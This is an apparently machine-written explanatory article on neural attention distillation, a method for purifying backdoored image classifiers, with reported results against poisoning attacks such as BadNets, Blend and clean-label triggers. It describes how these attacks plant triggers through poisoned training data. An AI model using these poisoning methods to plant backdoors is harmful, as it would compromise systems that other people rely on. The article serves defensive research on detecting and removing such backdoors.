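# Removing backdoors from neural networks by attention distillation

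## Backdoors in image classifiers and the task of removing them

A backdoor in an image classifier is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The network classifies ordinary images normally, but when an input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means altering a share of the training examples so that the network learns the backdoor along with its normal task. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and researchers have since proposed many other triggers and many defences.

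Some of these defences try to purify the finished network, which means changing its weights so that the backdoor stops working but the network stays accurate on ordinary images. Neural attention distillation (NAD) is one of them. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) train a copy of the backdoored network further on clean images, then train the backdoored network to imitate the copy's inner layers. Attention relation graph distillation (ARGD) followed in 2022, and several variants came after it.

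### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The simplest attack in the NAD experiments poisons the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes that run from airplanes to trucks. The attacker takes 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, or 10%, and overwrites a 3×3 block in the bottom right corner of each with a checkerboard of grey and white pixels. This changes only 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels. The attacker also changes the label of each stamped image to "airplane", the target label. The network then trains on the poisoned set in the ordinary way.

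Training adjusts the weights to lower the average error over all 50,000 images. The network learns the usual features of frogs, ships and so on from the 45,000 untouched images. The stamped images conflict with those features, since they include frogs and ships labeled "airplane", while very similar frogs and ships elsewhere in the set have their true labels. Only the checkerboard reliably separates the two groups. The network therefore learns to associate the checkerboard with "airplane", which removes the conflict without raising the error on clean images. Li and colleagues trained a network on such data, and it classified every triggered test image as an airplane while still classifying 85.65% of ordinary test images correctly.

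Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign detector that activated only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. Held-out images contain no trigger, so the backdoor neurons stay inactive and a routine check misses the backdoor. On handwritten digits, the backdoored networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean images than a normally trained network. The backdoor can also survive retraining for a new task. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

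### The defender's position

A user can end up with a backdoored network by outsourcing the training or by downloading a pretrained network and adapting it. NAD is designed for a defender who has a finished network from an untrusted source, can read and change its weights, and has a small clean subset of the training data, typically 5% (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). The defender does not know the trigger, the target label, or whether the network has a backdoor. Detection tools can help determine whether there is a backdoor but, as Li and colleagues point out, they do not remove it.

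NAD assumes that the defender has a clean subset of data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and describe access to clean held-out data as standard in the field. Nearly 60% of the defences they counted are applied to a network after training, as NAD is.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a purification has gone. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target label, and the defender wants it low. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

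ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_t | y ≠ y_t ],

where f is the network, T the operation that adds the trigger, y the true label of image x, and y_t the target label. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class already.

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes. If a backdoored network classifies 8,500 of the 10,000 unaltered images correctly, its ACC is 85%. The ASR is the share of the 9,000 non-airplane images that the network classifies as airplanes when they are stamped with the checkerboard. If it does so for 8,910 of them, the ASR is 8,910 / 9,000 = 99%. If the purified network classifies 8,100 clean images correctly and 450 triggered images as airplanes, ACC has fallen to 81% and ASR to 5%.

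ASR excludes images of airplanes because a clean network would classify most of them as airplanes with or without the trigger, which would inflate the rate. Even so, the lowest realistic ASR is slightly above zero. A clean network with 85% accuracy, whose errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would classify about 1.7% of the other images as airplanes. ASR also ignores errors other than the target label, so if the purified network classifies a frog with the trigger as a deer, that counts as a failed attack.

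Neither ASR nor ACC means much alone. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, included a baseline that discarded the backdoored weights and trained a new network on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Its ASR was a near-ideal 0.4%, but its ACC was only 50%.

Researchers can compute ASR because they planted the backdoor themselves. A real defender does not have the trigger and can measure only ACC, so they cannot tune a method's settings by checking how far ASR falls.

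The choice of test images also calls for some caution. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. This is normal practice. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler digit set MNIST, and only about 20% of papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, performance on the easy sets did not carry over to realistic ones.

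### The attacks

Nine attacks recur in work on attention distillation. BadNets is the checkerboard attack described above. The Trojan attack starts with a trained network and doesn't need the original training data. The attacker computes a small patch that strongly activates chosen neurons, then retrains part of the network so that the patch leads to the target label. Blend, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), mixes a pattern k into the whole image x as αk + (1 − α)x. The NAD tests used random noise as the pattern and α = 0.2, so each pixel kept 80% of its original value.

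All of these attacks change labels, so a person who looks through the training set may notice a frog labelled "airplane". The clean-label attack (CL, also called LC) avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues found that adding a trigger to such images is not enough, because the network can recognise an airplane from the picture without relying on the trigger. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class went above 50% ASR. They therefore distort each image slightly before adding the trigger, which makes the picture harder to classify and the network more reliant on the trigger.

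SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption without label poisoning*, adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class without changing their labels. The attacker has to alter more images than in attacks that change labels. In the paper's digit experiments, the attack weakened quickly once less than a fifth of the target class carried the stripes. Refool, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, also keeps the labels and overlays what looks like a reflection in a window pane. The reflections come from ordinary photographs and differ between poisoned images.

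In the remaining three attacks, the trigger depends on the image. Input-Aware generates a separate visible pattern for each image, WaNet slightly warps the whole image, and SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) hides a faint, image-specific signal.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark with 16 attacks and 27 defences, classify all nine along these lines:

| Attack | Trigger | Label of poisoned images | Pattern |
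|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | visible | changed | fixed |
| Trojan | visible | changed | fixed |
| Blend | invisible | changed | fixed |
| CL / LC | visible | unchanged | fixed |
| SIG | invisible | unchanged | fixed |
| Refool | invisible | unchanged | varies, but not computed from the image |
| WaNet | invisible | changed | sample-specific |
| Input-Aware | visible | changed | sample-specific |
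| SSBA | invisible | changed | sample-specific |

"Invisible" here means hard for a person to notice, which is a matter of degree. Turner and colleagues, for example, also built a fainter version of their corner pattern. Visibility and labels matter most to someone who can inspect the training set. A defender who has only the finished network never sees the poisoned images and must deal with the trigger's effect on the weights. Wu and colleagues also note that in the Trojan, WaNet and Input-Aware attacks, the attacker controls training as well as the data.

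### Three earlier ways to purify a network

Li and colleagues compared NAD with three existing methods, all of which use the clean subset.

Plain fine-tuning continues training on the clean subset with the ordinary classification loss. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why it can fail. If a neuron responds only to the trigger, it outputs zero on clean images, so gradient descent on those images does not change its weights. In their tests, fine-tuning lowered the success rate of a speech-recognition backdoor only from 77% to 43.5%. But it lowered that of a face-recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%, so inactive neurons cannot fully explain how fine-tuning affects backdoors. The network may also overfit a small clean subset and lose accuracy.

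Fine-pruning targets the silent neurons directly. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons from the least active upwards until accuracy drops below a set limit. The defender then fine-tunes the network to recover the lost accuracy. Fine-pruning reduced the speech backdoor's success rate to 2%. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that evades the pruning step by placing the backdoor in neurons that clean images also activate. This allows fine-tuning to change those neurons' weights. On traffic signs, plain fine-tuning left the ordinary backdoor with a success rate of 92.1% and the pruning-evading one with 41.9%. But the speech backdoor's success rate was 43.5% in the ordinary version and 52% in the evading one, and the face backdoor's fell to 0% in both.

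Mode connectivity repair (MCR) relies on a finding about trained networks: a curve through the space of possible weights can often join two of them so that every network along the curve is also accurate. Zhao and colleagues use the curve

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two end networks and t runs from 0 to 1. The defender trains only the middle point θ, on clean data, and then picks a network part of the way along, for instance at t = 0.1. A defender with a single backdoored network can use a fine-tuned copy as the other end. Li and colleagues put the same backdoored network at both ends and took t = 0.3. They also tried the fine-tuned copy, and it did no better.

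MCR's advantage over plain fine-tuning depends heavily on the setting. With 250 clean images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Zhao and colleagues measured an ASR of 63% after fine-tuning and 4.3% after MCR. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and a different architecture, the ASRs were 1.5% and 1.1%, so fine-tuning left almost no room for improvement.

### Knowledge distillation and activation maps

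Knowledge distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. A small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a large, well-trained network, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. Given a photograph of a truck, the teacher might assign a probability of 90% to "truck", 9% to "car" and 1% to everything else. The student learns to match these probabilities, often alongside the true label. Unlike the label, the probabilities show that this truck looks rather like a car. Later versions also train the student to match the teacher's intermediate layers, which can produce a better student.

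Purification uses the same procedure to remove a backdoor. The student is the backdoored network, and the teacher need not be larger or more accurate, as long as its backdoor is weaker. The defender can compare the two only on clean images, where a backdoored network already gives mostly correct answers. Matching the final answers would therefore leave little to correct, while matching the intermediate layers leaves more.

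A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The stack of channels is the layer's activation map, and its size is channels × height × width. In WRN-16-1, the small residual network that Li and colleagues used for most of their tests, the last block of layers turns a CIFAR-10 image into 64 channels of 8×8 values, or 4,096 numbers. The channels preserve position, so a checkerboard in the bottom right corner of the image produces high values near the bottom right of the channels that respond to it.

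Li and colleagues plotted all 64 channels for a triggered image and found that the response to the trigger was scattered over many of them. NAD therefore merges the channels into a single grid, called an attention map, before comparing student and teacher. The term is unrelated to self-attention in transformers. Against the BadNets backdoor, the procedure left an ASR of 3.81% with attention maps and 98.44% with raw activation maps.

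## How neural attention distillation works, step by step

### Attention transfer

NAD's attention maps come from attention transfer, a method for making small networks more accurate. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) trained a small image classifier both to give correct answers and to respond to the same parts of each picture as a larger, more accurate classifier.

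The method assumes that the size of a neuron's output indicates how much the neuron matters for a given image. Adding up these sizes across a layer's channels at each position should therefore give a map of which parts of the image most affect the layer's output. In a face-recognition network, Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that maps from the middle layers were strongest around the eyes, nose and lips, while maps from the top layers covered the whole face. Accurate networks also had peaks in their maps that weaker networks lacked, which suggested that a weaker network could improve by copying a stronger network's maps.

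Matching attention maps reduced the error modestly. WRN-16-1 misclassified 8.77% of the CIFAR-10 test images when trained alone, and 7.93% when trained to match the attention maps of a network twice as wide, which itself misclassified 6.31%. Matching the full activation maps, channel by channel, reduced the error only to 8.51%.

Attention transfer also helped when the student was already trained, which is closer to the situation in NAD. Zagoruyko and Komodakis took an 18-layer network trained to classify everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on about 5,000 pictures of birds. Its error was 28.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 27% with attention transfer from a 34-layer network, whose error was 26.5%.

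### From accuracy to purification

Li and colleagues kept the maps and the way of comparing them but changed the teacher. Attention transfer uses a bigger network that classifies better than the student. NAD instead uses a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network, which has a weaker backdoor but offers the student no gain in accuracy. In the BadNets experiment, plain fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy from 85.65% to 81.22%.

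*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), a later defence that also uses distillation, describes NAD as the first use of knowledge distillation against backdoors. In the standard procedure, the defender makes the teacher from the suspect network, so NAD doesn't need a trusted clean teacher. The implementation in the BackdoorBench benchmark, documented as *defense.nad*, also trains its own teacher unless the user supplies one. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) mistakenly lists a trusted clean teacher as a prerequisite and counts this as NAD's main weakness. The teacher usually keeps part of the backdoor, but the student can end up with less of it than the teacher.

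### The procedure

The defender starts with a suspect network and a clean subset, and proceeds as follows.

1. Copy the network.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the clean subset with the ordinary classification loss.
3. Freeze the copy's weights. The copy is now the teacher.
4. Take the original network, with its backdoor intact, as the student.
5. Run a batch of clean images through both networks. After each residual group, compute an attention map for the teacher and one for the student, and measure the distance between them.
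6. Adjust the student's weights to reduce its classification error and the distances together.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for a few passes through the clean subset, then keep the student and discard the teacher.

Plain fine-tuning stops after step 2 and uses the copy as the finished network. NAD goes back to the original network and fine-tunes that as well, using the fine-tuned copy as a guide. This takes little extra computation. Wu, Chen and colleagues calculate in the supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* that each batch in the second stage takes one backward pass and two forward passes, one of them through the teacher, while plain fine-tuning takes one of each.

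### The attention map and the loss

Let Fˡ be the activation map after residual group l. It has C channels, each a grid of H × W values, and Fᵢˡ is the grid of channel i. The attention map is

A(Fˡ) = |F₁ˡ|² + |F₂ˡ|² + … + |F_Cˡ|².

The squaring and adding happen separately at each position, so the result is a single grid of H × W values. On CIFAR-10, the three residual groups of WRN-16-1 give attention maps of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. The 8×8 map condenses 4,096 activation values into 64.

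Squaring gives strong responses extra weight, so a neuron with output 3 contributes nine times as much as one with output 1. Li and colleagues also tried maps without the square and maps that average over channels, and the squared sum did best overall.

The formula requires channels whose values correspond to positions in the image, as in a convolutional network. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that handle both images and text, therefore applies NAD only to the part of the model that processes images.

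The distance between the teacher's map and the student's map after group l is

d_l = ‖ A(F_Tˡ) / ‖A(F_Tˡ)‖₂ − A(F_Sˡ) / ‖A(F_Sˡ)‖₂ ‖₂.

The subscripts T and S stand for teacher and student, and ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared values in the grid. Dividing a map by its length removes its overall scale but keeps the relative sizes of its values. If every activation in the student doubled, every value in its map would quadruple, but the normalised map would stay the same. The student therefore cannot get closer to the teacher by making all its responses uniformly stronger or weaker, and has to change where it responds. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report that this normalisation is important for successful training.

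The total loss is the average, over all images x with labels y in the clean subset D, of

CE(F_S(x), y) + β · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K).

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 0.7 for 50%. K is the number of residual groups, which is three in WRN-16-1. The distillation weight β sets how much the distances count relative to the cross-entropy, and with β = 0 the procedure is plain fine-tuning. The formula has one β for all groups, but Wu and colleagues used 500 for the first group and 1,000 for each of the other two, following the settings recommended with the published code.

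### A worked example

Suppose that a layer has two channels of 2×2 values. For some image, the student's channels are

[[1, 0], [0, 3]] and [[0, 1], [1, 3]].

Squaring each value and adding the channels gives the student's attention map, [[1, 1], [1, 18]]. The bottom right corner has the largest value because both channels respond strongly there.

The teacher's channels for the same image are

[[1, 2], [2, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, 1]],

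which give the map [[2, 4], [4, 2]].

The student's map has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 324) ≈ 18.08, and the teacher's has length √(4 + 16 + 16 + 4) ≈ 6.32. Dividing each map by its length gives about [[0.06, 0.06], [0.06, 1.00]] for the student and [[0.32, 0.63], [0.63, 0.32]] for the teacher. The distance between these two grids is about 1.09. Because the values in a map are never negative, the largest possible distance is √2 ≈ 1.41, which occurs when the two networks respond at entirely different positions.

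Training lowers this distance by changing the student's weights. If the two 3s in the bottom right corner fell to 1, the student's map would become [[1, 1], [1, 2]] and the distance would drop to about 0.57. The loss does not constrain how activation is divided among the channels. If the student had the teacher's two channels in the opposite order, its map would be the same as the teacher's, so the distance would be zero.

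A backdoored network's attention map might show a hot spot in one corner for an image with the checkerboard trigger, but the defender has no such images. On clean images the two networks' maps are likely to be much more alike, and NAD can use only those smaller differences.

### Training settings

WRN-16-1 has 16 layers and only about 200,000 weights. Li and colleagues trained the student on the 5% clean subset for 10 epochs (passes through the subset), or about 400 updates for CIFAR-10. They used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 images, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001. They also fine-tuned the teacher for 10 epochs.

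The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after every two epochs. By the fifth epoch it was a hundredth of its initial value, so most of the change in the weights happens early. In one BadNets run, the student developed like this:

| After epoch | ASR (%) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (backdoored) | 100 | 85.86 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 47.25 |
| 2 | 9.81 | 77.91 |
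| 3 | 5.12 | 81.12 |
| 4 | 5.80 | 80.83 |
| 5 | 4.21 | 81.55 |

After the first epoch, the student misclassified more than half of the clean images, so its low ASR at that point is little evidence that the backdoor was gone. Accuracy recovered over the next two epochs without most of the backdoor returning. Li and colleagues advise stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, for example at epoch 5. When they trained for 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to its imperfect teacher.

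Li and colleagues also altered the training images at random each time the student saw them. They padded each image with a 4-pixel border and cropped it back to size at a random position, flipped some images horizontally, and blanked out a random 9×9 square (Cutout). They made the same changes when testing plain fine-tuning for comparison, which matters because these changes can weaken a backdoor by themselves. For instance, they suggest that the black edges left by padding resemble the BadNets checkerboard. Since the edges appear on images with correct labels, they may teach the network to ignore the trigger.

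Cutout alone, with a smaller 3×3 square, left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 59.80% over six attacks. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, left 69.69%. The results varied widely between attacks. Cutout reduced the ASR of Blend to 15.30% but left SIG at 99.95%, while Mixup reduced Refool to 8.76% but left Blend at 99.11%. Neither is a general defence, but both show that an attack can look weak or strong depending on how the defender distorts the clean images.

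### Results against six attacks

The main experiment compared NAD with plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair (MCR). All four used the same 5% of clean data. The attackers had poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training set. Li and colleagues tested Refool on GTSRB and the other five attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists ASR, then ACC, in per cent.

| Defence | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | CL | SIG | Refool | Average |
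|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 85.65 | 100 / 81.24 | 99.97 / 84.95 | 99.21 / 82.43 | 99.91 / 84.36 | 95.16 / 82.38 | 99.04 / 83.50 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.18 / 81.22 | 71.76 / 77.88 | 36.60 / 81.22 | 75.08 / 81.73 | 9.18 / 81.28 | 14.38 / 80.34 | 37.36 / 80.61 |
| Fine-pruning | 99.73 / 81.14 | 41.00 / 78.17 | 93.62 / 81.13 | 29.88 / 79.32 | 74.26 / 81.60 | 63.49 / 80.64 | 67.00 / 80.50 |
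| MCR | 4.65 / 80.94 | 41.25 / 78.76 | 64.33 / 80.34 | 32.95 / 79.04 | 1.62 / 80.94 | 8.76 / 78.84 | 25.59 / 79.81 |
| NAD | 4.77 / 81.17 | 19.63 / 79.16 | 4.04 / 81.68 | 9.18 / 80.34 | 2.52 / 81.95 | 3.18 / 80.73 | 7.22 / 80.83 |

NAD reduced the average attack success rate from 99.04% to 7.22% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.66 points, a slightly smaller drop than with any of the other methods. MCR did slightly better on BadNets and SIG but left much more of the Trojan, Blend and CL backdoors. Li and colleagues suspect that triggers built from complex noise make it harder for MCR to find a good path between networks. MCR was also slower, with 100 epochs of training.

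NAD's lead over plain fine-tuning varies by attack. It is 66 points on CL and 52 on Trojan, which together make up about two thirds of the total difference. On SIG the lead is under 7 points, because plain fine-tuning had already removed most of the backdoor.

Fine-pruning ends with a round of fine-tuning, yet it left the BadNets attack success rate at 99.73%, while fine-tuning alone reduced it to 17.18%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the last convolutional layer of WRN-16-1, which has so few neurons that ordinary and backdoor functions probably share them, in which case pruning cannot remove one without the other. This may explain why pruning achieved little, but not why fine-tuning achieved so much less after pruning than without it. Fine-pruning's 67% average is therefore a poor guide to how it performs on larger networks.

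Li and colleagues chose a separate β for each attack, which favours NAD because a real defender could not do this directly. The table also gives only one figure per experiment, without showing how much results would vary if the experiment were repeated. It lists NAD's ASR against BadNets as 4.77%, but the figure elsewhere in the same paper is 3.81%. This difference does not affect the comparison with plain fine-tuning, but it is larger than the gap between NAD and MCR on BadNets and about as large as their gap on SIG. Some later benchmarks found a smaller gain over plain fine-tuning.

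Li and colleagues also tested an all-target version of BadNets, in which the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one, so it labels an airplane as a car and a car as a bird. This backdoor is harder to plant, and its ASR was only 79% before NAD reduced it to 9.7%.

### How much clean data NAD needs

With 1% of the training data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10, NAD left an average attack success rate of 35.93% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.69 points. Plain fine-tuning reached about the same attack success rate with five times as many images. A shortage of clean data affects both stages of NAD, because the same images train the teacher and then the student.

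With 20% of the data, both NAD and MCR removed nearly all of the six backdoors. Plain fine-tuning also improved a great deal and came within about 10 points of them, whereas with 5% it trailed NAD by 30 points. Fine-pruning gained almost nothing from having more than 5%. So NAD's advantage over plain fine-tuning shrinks as clean data becomes plentiful, although most defenders can't expect to have 10,000 trusted images out of 50,000.

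### How clean images can weaken a backdoor

During purification, both parts of the student's loss depend only on clean images, which don't activate the backdoor. In principle, a student could match its teacher perfectly on every clean image and still classify every image with a checkerboard trigger as an airplane. NAD can therefore change how the network classifies triggered images only indirectly, and it is not obvious why this should work.

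Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write down what a defender who knew the trigger would minimise:

L_clean(θ) − L_bd(θ).

Here θ is the network's weights, L_clean is the loss on clean images with their true labels, and L_bd is the loss on triggered images with the target label. A high L_bd means the network no longer assigns the target label to triggered images. The defender cannot compute L_bd without the trigger, so plain fine-tuning leaves it out. NAD replaces it with the distances between attention maps, which the defender can compute but which have no fixed relation to L_bd.

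Wei and colleagues then examined what plain fine-tuning does to L_bd. They fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors, using all the clean data available so that a shortage of images could not be the cause of any failure. Next they drew a straight line from the backdoored weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and measured both losses along it, at the points

θ_t = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀).

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss rose for BadNets but stayed low for WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA, so those three backdoors survived. Wei and colleagues continued along the same line past the fine-tuned network, to t between 1 and 2. There the backdoor loss rose sharply while the clean loss barely changed, so fine-tuning had moved the network in a useful direction but not far enough.

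They explain this with a short calculation. Training on poisoned data should leave the network near a minimum of the backdoor loss. Close to a minimum, the first-order change is zero and the second-order term dominates:

L_bd(θ_t) − L_bd(θ₀) ≈ (t²/2) · (θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ₁ − θ₀),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_bd at θ₀. The backdoor loss then grows with the square of the distance travelled. It need not grow in every direction, though. At a minimum, H can be zero along some directions, and a network could travel far along one of these and keep its backdoor. Both the distance and the direction matter.

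NAD may help with either. The BadNets run above fits the idea of distance, since the first epoch moved the weights so far that the network lost nearly half its accuracy. But Li and colleagues used the same training settings for plain fine-tuning, and the CL backdoor still had an ASR of 75.08% afterward, compared with 9.18% after NAD. The high learning rate cannot explain that difference, so the distances between attention maps must be changing where the student's weights end up.

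Li and colleagues argue that distillation works because the attention map merges all channels, and so passes a training signal even to backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. The formula only partly supports this. The derivative of |Fᵢ|² is 2Fᵢ, so a neuron whose output is exactly zero receives no signal through the squared-sum map, and one with a faint output receives a faint signal. Most of the effect probably comes through neurons that respond to both ordinary image content and the trigger, and a network as small as WRN-16-1 is likely to have many of these. Changing such a neuron to match the teacher on clean images also changes how it responds to the checkerboard.

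Li and colleagues had planted the backdoors themselves, so they could draw attention maps of triggered images. These maps are consistent with an effect of this kind. In the backdoored networks, the maps after all three residual groups were concentrated on the corner with the trigger. For BadNets, plain fine-tuning, MCR and NAD each almost eliminated that concentration in the last group. For CL, only MCR and NAD eliminated it. However, the maps show that the response moved but not what caused it to move, and each map covers only a single image.

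Retraining a backdoored network with the real trigger can be less effective than NAD. Li and colleagues tried this using correctly labeled images that carried the trigger. It left an ASR of 3.91% for BadNets, about the same as NAD, but 25.23% for CL, compared with NAD's 9.18%. With triggers reconstructed by MESA, which estimates what the trigger looks like, the ASR was 4.96% for BadNets and 31.23% for CL. Li and colleagues take this to mean that retraining on triggered images works when a few neurons carry the backdoor, and that the CL backdoor is spread more widely. The comparison is not quite even, because they adjusted NAD's β to each attack but ran the MESA code with its original settings, apart from the amount of data.

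## Choosing the teacher, and how much of the backdoor it keeps

NAD makes its teacher by plain fine-tuning, which is often a weak defence on its own. In the main experiment, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 75.08% for CL and 71.76% for Trojan, while NAD's students ended at 9.18% and 19.63%. If the teachers resembled those fine-tuned networks, the students kept much less of the backdoor than their teachers did.

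The true gap is uncertain, because Li and colleagues do not report the teachers' ASR. The two high figures come from networks fine-tuned until training converged, while the teachers were fine-tuned for only 10 epochs. An independent comparison in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also found large gaps, though not for every attack. Its results are averages over 14 backdoored networks per attack. For BadNets on GTSRB, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 99.99% and NAD left 9.22%. For the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the figures were 97.14% and 52.74%. But for an unusually strong version of SIG on GTSRB, both methods left an ASR of about 96.6%.

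NAD's loss does not reward a student for being cleaner than its teacher. If the student's weights were identical to the teacher's, every distance between attention maps would be zero, and the cross-entropy would be as low as fine-tuning had made it for the teacher. The teacher's weights are therefore a very good solution to the student's training problem, and a student with those weights would have exactly the teacher's backdoor. Other good solutions exist because the loss does not constrain how the student responds to a trigger. Which solution the student reaches depends on its starting weights and how training changes them.

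### Teachers and students measured separately

In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) measured the ASR of teachers as well as students. They worked with encoders, which learn from unlabelled images to turn a picture into a list of features. A user then trains a small classifier on those features for a particular task. The two attacks were BadEncoder, in which the attacker controls the encoder's training, and BASSL, in which the attacker only poisons the training images.

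They used 5% of the training data to make four kinds of teacher from each backdoored encoder. Two of the methods were plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning. The other two were ANP, which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances, and MOTH, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The backdoored encoder then learned to match the teacher's attention maps. The table gives ASR in per cent, averaged over three classification tasks. Without a defence, the averages were 99.17% for BadEncoder and 62.01% for BASSL.

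| Teacher made by | BadEncoder: teacher | BadEncoder: student | BASSL: teacher | BASSL: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.60 | 27.50 | 13.91 | 9.32 |
| Fine-pruning | 24.51 | 19.67 | 17.53 | 11.90 |
| ANP | 29.42 | 32.48 | 10.80 | 8.33 |
| MOTH | 34.35 | 17.51 | 32.57 | 29.16 |

(Han and colleagues print 29.51% for the fine-pruned teacher under BadEncoder, but their three results for it average 24.51%.)

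The student had a lower ASR than its teacher in six of the eight cases. One exception was NAD's standard arrangement, a fine-tuned teacher, under BadEncoder. The student's ASR was higher there, mostly because of the house-number task, where the teacher had an ASR of 37.06% and the student 51.71%.

Students ranked in the same order as their teachers by how much of the BASSL backdoor they kept, but with BadEncoder the teacher with the strongest backdoor produced the student with the weakest. The BadEncoder result may be unreliable, because several pairs of accuracy and ASR recur to the second decimal in experiments with different settings. This suggests copying errors, and one of these pairs contributes to the 17.51% for MOTH. The absolute ASR values are also inflated because Han and colleagues count images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, even a perfect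 classifier would have an ASR of 10%.

Han and colleagues recommend the fine-tuned teacher because the teacher itself had the best balance of accuracy and ASR overall. But its students did not clearly outperform those of the fine-pruned teacher, which had a lower ASR under BadEncoder and a slightly higher one under BASSL, at similar accuracy.

The student's initial weights also affected how much of the backdoor remained. With a fine-tuned teacher against the BadEncoder attack, the attack success rate was 27.50% for a student that started as the backdoored encoder, 17.48% for one that started with random weights, and 15.27% for one first trained on the clean subset alone. Accuracy was close to 70% in all three cases. So at least part of the backdoor left in an ordinary NAD student probably comes from its own initial weights rather than from the teacher.

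### Four pairings of teacher and student

Li and colleagues compared four pairings on the five CIFAR-10 attacks, always with 5% of the training data:

| Teacher | Student at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored network | Fine-tuned copy | ASR fell only slightly |
| Fine-tuned copy | Fine-tuned copy | ASR fell sharply |
| Fine-tuned copy | Backdoored network | Standard NAD |
| New network trained on the clean subset | Backdoored network | ASR fell by more than 80% on average, but clean accuracy fell much further than with standard NAD |

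A new network has no backdoor to pass on, and a student taught by one did better against Trojan than in standard NAD. However, the student is less accurate, because the teacher learns poor features from only 2,500 images and the student copies some of them.

Even with more clean data, a defender gains little by replacing the fine-tuned teacher with a clean, newly trained one, at least on these attacks. Li and colleagues compared the two types of teacher using 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training data. At 20%, the newly trained teacher lowered the student's ASR by only another 0.15 percentage points and reduced accuracy by 2.5 points.

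### Teachers with a different architecture

A newly trained teacher can have a different architecture from the student. In the name WRN-16-1, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for the number of channels. A WRN-40-2 teacher has twice as many channels as a WRN-16-1 student, so a defender could not compare their activation maps channel by channel. The defender can compare their attention maps instead, because these merge the channels and have the same height and width across this family of networks.

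Li and colleagues trained five such teachers on 5% of the data and used each to purify a WRN-16-1 backdoored with BadNets. All figures are percentages.

| Teacher | Teacher's ACC | Student's ASR | Student's ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-10-2 | 63.78 | 4.68 | 78.36 |
| WRN-16-1 | 61.21 | 4.55 | 74.53 |
| WRN-16-2 | 64.25 | 3.04 | 78.68 |
| WRN-40-1 | 63.35 | 2.95 | 78.87 |
| WRN-40-2 | 64.53 | 3.74 | 79.07 |

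All five students ended with a low ASR, between 2.95% and 4.68%. The differences mean little, because a clean network with 79% accuracy would score about 2.3% through ordinary errors. In the main experiment, which used a fine-tuned teacher, the same attack ended with an ASR of 4.77%. So for BadNets, it hardly mattered whether the teacher had some of the backdoor or none. But plain fine-tuning already removes most of this backdoor, so CL or Trojan would have been a harder test.

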